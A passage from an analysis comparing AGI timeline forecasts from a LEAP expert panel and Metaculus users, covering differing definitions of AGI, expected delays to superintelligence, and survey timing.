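| 20% | Before late March 2028 | 2039 | At least 11 years |
| 40% | Late 2029 | 2050 | About 20 years |
| 60% | Early 2033 | 2065 | About 32 years |

Putting the forecasts in the same form widens the gap between the two medians from 20 years to 27, because LEAP's overall median is about 2057.

The two forecasts also concern different events. LEAP's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every office occupation at a reasonable price and convince most of the panel. Metaculus's has to pass four fairly short tests, one of them with a robot. Both forecasts could be right if the harder milestone came decades after the easier one.

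Metaculus users seem to expect a much shorter delay. On another question, their median forecast is 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, with a 25% chance of more than 117 months. Counting from September 2027, those delays would end in January 2030 and June 2037. Adding medians is rough, and only 357 people answered the question about the delay. But a superintelligent AI could presumably outperform a good professional at any office job, so these users would probably expect something like LEAP's AGI in the 2030s, even allowing a few years for costs to fall and the panel to agree. LEAP's experts put the chance of that by 2039 at only 20%.

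Timing may explain a little of the remaining gap. The LEAP experts answered in April and May 2026, before the Metaculus figures, and Metaculus's date for weakly general AI became about nine months earlier during the year. Neither wording nor timing can explain the roughly two decades that remain.
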